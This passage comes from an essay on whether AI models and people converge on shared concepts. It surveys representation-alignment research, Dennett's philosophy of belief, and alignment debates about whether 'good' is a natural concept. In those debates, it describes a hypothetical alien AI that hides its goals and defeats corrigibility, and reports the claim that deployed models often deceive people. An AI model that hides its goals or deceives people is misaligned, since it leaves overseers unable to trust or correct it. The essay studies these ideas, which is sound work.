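*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that representations agree perfectly across one simple class of networks, those whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Ziyin and Chuang explain the theorem in a later paper, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025).

Suppose such a network has to predict the two quantities $4x_1$ and $x_2$ from the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary equally, and the data contain equal amounts of noise in both. Its middle layer could hold $ax_1$ and $bx_2$, which the next layer multiplies by $4/a$ and $1/b$. Every choice of $a$ and $b$ gives the same forecasts. But the similarity between two inputs in the middle layer is

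$$a^2x_1x_1' + b^2x_2x_2',$$

so a network with $a = b$ and one with $a = 10b$ arrange the inputs very differently. Nearly all the perfect solutions disagree with each other in this way.

Training picks out one of them. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data. To a good approximation, this favours solutions in which noise in individual examples disturbs the weights as little as possible. In this example, that means minimising

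$$a^2 + b^2 + \frac{16}{a^2} + \frac{1}{b^2},$$

which gives $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. If a second network receives $x_1$ in other units, so that its numbers are ten times larger, its best solution still makes $a$ twice $b$. The two networks therefore arrange the inputs identically, apart from an overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove this for networks of any depth and sufficient width, and for every pair of layers.

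The agreement is easy to break. Many researchers also use *weight decay*, which penalises large weights. If weight decay alone determined which solution each network reached, the first network would still have $a = 2b$. In the second, a small weight would be enough to turn the larger numbers into $ax_1$, so it would end up with $a \approx 6.3b$. Ziyin and Chuang list five other ways to break the result, such as transforming the quantities that the networks must predict. Another is to give each network some information that the other lacks, as is usual with pictures and text.

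This agreement comes from the training method, not from any of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the solutions make the same forecasts and fit in the same network, but the training method selects one of them. A predictor that learned another way could be just as accurate and have a different representation. The theorem shows that networks can align because of how people train them, even when accurate prediction doesn't require it.

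### Equal forecasts from different representations

The last layer is a special case, because a network's forecasts depend directly on it. Many language models and classifiers calculate the probability of an answer $y$ as

$$P(y\mid x) \propto e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final list of numbers for the input $x$ and $g(y)$ is a list of weights for the answer. If we compare each answer with a reference answer $y_0$, we get

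$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)} .$$

With enough sufficiently different answers, these equations determine $f(x)$. So if two models always give exactly the same probabilities, a linear map can convert either model's final representation into the other's. In terms of the gas example, each can be recovered from the other by a simple rule.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that this guarantee no longer holds when the forecasts are only nearly the same. They constructed pairs of models whose representations had almost no linear relationship. As they increased the size of the answer weights, a standard measure of the difference between the forecasts fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of the representations stayed at or below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

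This can happen because the equations contain logarithms. If one model gives "frog" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their forecasts are almost identical, but the logarithms differ by about 7. Such differences hardly affect the ordinary training loss. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter measure that is sensitive to them, and prove that models close by that measure must have similar representations.

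Something similar happened in practice when two networks of the same kind were trained separately on small photographs, each with its final representation restricted to two numbers. The networks did about equally well on new photographs, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks ended up more alike, which supports the idea that larger models agree more.

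*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the internal workings of networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. People had bred some of the networks on a website by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. The researchers trained others with gradient descent to draw the same images. In the bred networks, changing a single weight could alter one meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth opened. In the trained ones, similar changes tended to distort the picture haphazardly. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary training tends to split one concept into several disconnected pieces and to mix together things that should be independent.

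Producing a picture of a skull is a tiny task, and networks that must do many things may have less freedom in how they represent the world. Still, both results weaken the inference that networks that perform equally well share the same concepts. The results matter especially for explicit concepts, because changing one part of a network has predictable effects only if that part represents something.

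### Networks and people

Some human concepts appear in networks without anyone building them in. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur within a few pixels of each other in photographs, and colour words by their similarity inside two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar the colours look to people. The photographs are the better evidence, because the language models learned from text written by people who can see colours.

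Adversarial images are evidence against convergence. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier confident that a picture of a cat shows a truck. The classifier may agree with people about nearly every ordinary photograph and still draw the boundary of "cat" in a very different place.

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two boundaries closer by giving a network each picture at several resolutions and combining the guesses from its different layers. They reported strong resistance to attack. Images optimised to fool the network also looked to people like what the network mistook them for, which suggested that its concepts had become more like people's. But Jie Zhang and colleagues later found that the defence worked mostly by making successful attacks hard to find, and stronger attacks removed most of the reported resistance. The recognisable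 images don't show that the network and people draw the boundary in the same place.

Even when a network has a concept that people lack, people may be able to learn it. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns behind its choice of moves and kept those that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and afterwards solved more positions of the same kind than they had before.

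This supports claim 1c, that general-purpose systems can learn each other's concepts when they need to. The support is limited because only four players took part and the researchers had already discarded the concepts that were hard to teach. AlphaZero and the grandmasters also play on the same board by the same rules, so they agree in advance about what the parts of their world are.

Another approach is to translate a network's activity into words. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A correct answer shows that a human concept can be recovered from the activity. But the translating model learned its concepts from human text, so it could easily miss anything that people have no words for.

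### How much shared data and design explain

Some of the alignment between networks doesn't come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their average CKA was 0.864 when their weights were still random and 0.612 after training, so training made the models less alike. Similar designs turn similar texts into similar activity even before training. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues did, wouldn't necessarily remove this effect, because untrained networks do respond to the same text in related ways.

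Similar design can't easily explain why vision and language models agree, since a picture and its caption have no surface features in common. Shared data can explain more of the agreement. People took the pictures and wrote the text, mostly about the same kinds of things, and both come largely from the internet. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make AI systems that resemble people, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Either of these influences could make models converge even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

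The models of matter allow a more direct comparison between the effects of training data and architecture. When Edamadaka and colleagues drew a family tree of the models by similarity, the models were grouped first by training data and then by architecture. Two versions of the MACE model were far apart on the tree despite having very similar architectures. One had learned from small molecules and the other from materials. If the structure of matter alone determined the representation, the two versions should have been close together.

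So shared design probably explains much of the raw similarity between language models, and shared data probably explains much of the similarity between vision and language models. The galaxy spectra are the hardest case to explain this way, because agreement between spectra and images increased with how well the models encoded physical properties. Even in that case, most of the image models had been trained on similar collections of ordinary photographs.

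Testing the convergent abstraction hypothesis would require more varied learners than these, especially ones with more varied goals. Nearly all these networks learned to classify, reconstruct or predict what people had recorded. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question of whether representations converge as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of their own actions.

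## Concepts of minds and values

A network that learns from text and photographs is partly learning to predict people, because people wrote the text and chose what to photograph. People predict each other with concepts such as belief and desire. If a friend thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry, we can predict that the friend will take an umbrella without knowing anything about the friend's neurons.

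In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this method the *intentional strategy*. We first treat something as a rational agent. Next, we work out what it ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. Then we work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival, food and comfort. Finally, we predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. This often leaves several possible actions but rules out most others. In a typical chess position, for example, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

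### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a difficulty involving hypothetical Martians who understand people as completely as an engineer understands a thermostat. They could track every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If belief is only a shortcut for less capable minds, then whether people have beliefs seems to depend on who is watching them.

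Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The order is therefore a mediating concept between the broker's movements and later share prices:

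$$P(\text{prices} \mid \text{exact movements}) \approx P(\text{prices} \mid \text{order}).$$

This shows that the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, but not that the Martians need it. They can forecast the actual prices without asking what would have happened if the broker had dialled differently. The pattern would be more useful to a Martian who wanted to change the prices, because without it the Martian would have to simulate each possible intervention separately.

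Dennett's other example is a forecasting contest between a Martian and a human who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. From her side of the conversation, the human gathers that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine, and so predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate the paths of an enormous number of particles, including those involved when the car slows down five miles away and avoids a collision. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

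When Dennett presented the example in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could simulate the human too, and so would know in advance what the human would say. Dennett accepted this but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the human's forecast came true, since the human knew almost nothing about the events on the road.

The human succeeds with very little data. Like the apprentice with imprecise measurements and unlimited computing, a Martian who had heard only the telephone call could reach much the same forecast without the concept of belief. No real predictor has that much computing power, so a real predictor of people needs the concepts of belief and desire or something that serves the same purpose.

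Dennett also argued that the Martians couldn't lack these concepts altogether. To bet against the human, a Martian has to treat its opponent as someone who has made a prediction and wants to win. Dennett thought that any beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must see themselves this way, even if they fail to see people this way. This is plausible for Martians who make bets, but less so for a program that only forecasts, since a weather model can predict storms without representing itself.

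### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gave a general account of what the Martians would miss. He printed several frames of 900 dots, in which each row repeated ten black dots followed by ten white ones. Random noise had changed some dots. The black bars were still visible in most frames, but in one the noise hid them completely.

One way to send a frame to someone else is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Another is to send the rule and a list of exceptions. If a fraction $p$ of the dots break the rule, an efficient list takes about

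$$900\left[p\log_2\frac1p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}\right]\text{ bits.}$$

This comes to about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are. If half are wrong, it comes to the full 900, so the rule saves nothing. According to Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description.

Two people can rightly use different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple rule and accepts some losses. Brown uses a more complicated rule that also predicts much of the noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Suppose each bet wins or loses one dollar and Jones is wrong 25% of the time. Jones then gains an average of 50 cents per bet, and Brown gains 90 cents. But if Brown's calculations take more than 1.8 times as long, Jones can make more money by placing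 more bets.

Recognising a pattern can reduce the computation needed for prediction far more when the pattern is a mind. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Some groups of cells move across the grid, and in principle someone could assemble enough of them into a computer that plays chess. One estimate puts a self-copying computer of this kind at about $10^{13}$ cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can predict the next move by looking for a good one, without having to update trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times.

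In Dennett's view, beliefs are real in the same way, because describing people in terms of beliefs makes them much easier to predict. He thought beliefs needn't correspond to separate structures in the brain. Jerry Fodor thought they did, which would make beliefs explicit in the sense used earlier for energy. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which people would give up the concept of belief. Dennett replied that the better pattern might take too much work to use. This reply is weaker for an AI system, which might be able to do calculations that are impractical for people.

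Dennett also thought that two good accounts of one person's mind could conflict. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a detailed theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behavior well overall, but they sometimes disagree, even about matters of life and death. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither Brown nor Jones can find a way to improve. Dennett concluded that there might be no fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs. Because the theories make different predictions, they aren't interchangeable like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, to which Donald Davidson had compared such theories.

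If this can happen, two capable predictors could both rely on belief and desire and still not share an account of anyone's mind. But it can happen only if neither is forecasting as well as possible. Suppose that when they disagree, Brown gives an event a 90% chance and Jones gives it 10%, and each is right half the time. A third predictor who knew both theories could give it 50% and would average 1 bit of surprise per event by the usual measure, while Brown and Jones would each average 1.74. The theorem about causal states applies only to the best predictors, so it doesn't require Brown and Jones to agree.

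Dennett's test also reveals little about how hard it is to extract a pattern from a system. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system properly contains a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This is close to requiring that a simple rule can recover a concept, and the length of the translation is also central to the dispute about AI.

### Which concepts might be alien

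Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that AI doesn't think in human concepts and "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggested that this belief explained most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI. Yudkowsky took a more moderate position in the comments, where he divided concepts into three grades.

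He expected the most overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about possible actions. This seems reasonable, since what counts as a handle or an obstacle depends on the body that deals with it.

Yudkowsky expected the least overlap in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example was "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a feature of the environment, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to human effort. It might instead classify problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI, but he considered both human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, heavily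 reflective.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, suggests that an advanced AI that has learned to recognise dogs or tables will probably keep using much the same features as people do, because there may be no better way to recognise them. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, since people keep replacing their own. We have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks had, but a very different physics. The essay also predicts that an AI will invent concepts for specialised activities, as people invented the pawn for chess.

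Electrons belong to theoretical physics, so the essay and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about them. Both could be right if an AI reasons with a better theory that doesn't explicitly include electrons, but from which a physicist could still work out what the electrons are doing.

In his 2023 review of Wentworth's work, Soares guessed that if the definition of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include everyday concepts such as windows, there are probably a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind uses depends heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. If so, different predictors needn't use the same abstractions, even though the world has good summaries. Soares was therefore less hopeful than Wentworth that naturalness could help to describe human values.

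### Modelling values without holding them

Reflective concepts may be less of a barrier for an AI that has to predict people. Whether Alice finds a book easy to understand depends on her mind, which is part of the AI's environment. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that any reflective concept can be restated as facts about the person who uses it. People usually predict Alice by imagining themselves in her place. An AI with a very different mind couldn't rely on that, but it could learn to predict her from her behavior.

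Another commenter argued that efficient models of people will include their values as fairly explicit variables, because people pursue goals consistently enough that modelling those goals saves a lot of computation. With less confidence, the commenter expected the models to include what people would come to value after more thought. For example, someone who watches a young cousin grow up can partly foresee what the cousin will care about as an adult. Knowing what people are likely to conclude also helps to predict what they say before they reach that conclusion, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes.

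A third participant objected that people's choices often conflict with the values they profess. The reply was that a good predictor would represent both, because what people believe about their own values also affects what they do.

This argument is strong for predictors with limited computing power, for the same reason that the human did so well in the contest with the Martian. But it doesn't show that they must agree on the details. Brown and Jones both explain Ella's behavior by her desires, yet disagree about what she desires.

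A system can also represent a value without holding it. A swindler may understand what a victim cares about and use that knowledge to cheat them. The commenter who expected AI systems to model human values saw no reason to expect the systems' own goals to resemble those values. The commenter hoped researchers could find the representation inside an AI and use it as a starting point for giving the AI better goals.

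Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about this step. He doubted that current machine-learning methods could reliably make an AI pursue what its builders intended, even if their intention had a fairly short translation into the AI's concepts. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that his hopes depended mostly on other methods.

### What would follow if translation failed

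Wentworth thought there was about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about alien concepts. If Yudkowsky was right, Wentworth thought a 99% chance of disaster was a reasonable estimate.

He first described an extreme case, in which people build AI systems far more powerful than themselves and human concepts can't be translated faithfully into the systems' internal language. A translation might be too long to fit in the system. Nobody could give the AI human values, or make it follow instructions as people meant them. Corrigibility would fail too, unless it was natural enough for even a very alien mind to represent. An AI that cared about keeping humans alive would care about its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fitted the concept but needed fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside the AI would find only loose correlations with human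 concepts, which would break down in new situations. The AI would also know that its goals differed from people's, so it would have a reason to hide its own.

One commenter pointed out that an AI this alien couldn't understand human science either. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments and would be bad at manipulating people. This is a good objection to the extreme case, especially for systems that learn from human text. But Wentworth described that case as a simplification. He thought it more likely that a faithful translation would exist but be very long, so people would have to be very precise to get it into the system. An AI could then understand chemistry textbooks and still have only a rough version of what people mean by harm.

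Wentworth expects that if natural abstraction mostly works, most human concepts will have short, faithful translations. All these methods of controlling an AI would then be possible again, though the translations alone wouldn't make it safe.

### Is "good" a natural concept?

The most important concept to translate may be "good", and people use the word for different things. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth (2025) separated what people value from what they call good. He identified a person's values by the yearning they feel when they imagine something, such as a night of dancing or a favourite meal. He described goodness as whatever people tell each other to value. Some of its rules, such as not stealing, help people trust each other. Others come from feelings about cleanliness or from politics, or seem designed to make children easier to manage.

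What people value can conflict with what they have been taught is good. Many societies have taught that attraction between men is wrong. This usually hasn't removed the attraction, but it has made many men ashamed of it. A predictor that treated values and goodness as the same thing would misjudge either what these men want or what they are willing to say.

Commenters thought two concepts might not be enough. One said that a value can begin as a social message, for example when a twelve-year-old copies a style of dress from older girls and then sincerely loves it. Another valued helping sick friends but felt no yearning at the thought of doing their shopping. Wentworth agreed that a message becomes part of a person's values once it produces the feeling by itself, but this doesn't cover values people endorse without the feeling.

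In 2026 the debate turned to what AI models had already learned. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses some people's belief about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3, that training can find a general concept of good. If the concept is natural, handing important decisions to such systems is safer than it seems, and retraining them to serve narrower goals might even do harm. If it is only *locally convergent*, like the body shape that sharks and dolphins share, the model's agreement with people could break down once a powerful system pursued its version of good as hard as it could. The post leaves open which is true.

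One commenter guessed that "good" isn't natural. Another argued that human moral instincts evolved in primates that live in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so all human cultures might share a concept of good that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants would lack. A third replied that instincts and concepts are different, since people are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic but have concepts of both.

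David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, is more confident. According to *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, davidad previously had one of the most complete plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 discussion with the AI safety advocate Gabriel Alfour, davidad said that leading language models had come to grasp the natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. From 2016 to 2023, davidad had taken programs such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system could become a brilliant strategist without becoming moral. Davidad still thought this was possible, but now believed that the most efficient way to become so capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent.

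Alfour replied that neither people nor language models had found such a concept. Moral intuitions and theories both fail badly outside familiar situations, and models give contradictory answers depending on how a question is worded. If morality were as natural as the integral, Alfour would expect an agreed definition and settled solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad answered that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined the integral, and that rights to life and property are early solutions of the same kind.

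They also disagreed about the evidence. Davidad relied mostly on long conversations with models and thought existing tests measured the concept poorly. Alfour objected that such conversations gradually change a person's judgement, and that models tend to reflect the person they are talking to. Davidad also pointed to experiments in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave in many others, and suggested that good behaviour could spread similarly. This would make sense if a model had a general concept of good and bad that affected much of what it did.

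Both agreed that deployed models often deceive people. Davidad blamed hostile instructions and the way developers train models to write code, and said that the models have the concept of good but don't reliably act on it.

These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so even perfect agreement with people wouldn't show that "good" is natural. A locally convergent concept would produce the same agreement. Better evidence would come from systems that had learned about people without reading their moral opinions, or from cases far outside the training data.

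A post on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Moral realism* proposes a stronger thesis, that a sizeable share of possible minds, including human minds, would come to want roughly the same things if they reflected for long enough. This could be true even if there are no objective moral facts. But a mind could understand exactly what people mean by "good" and still want something else, no matter how long it reflected.
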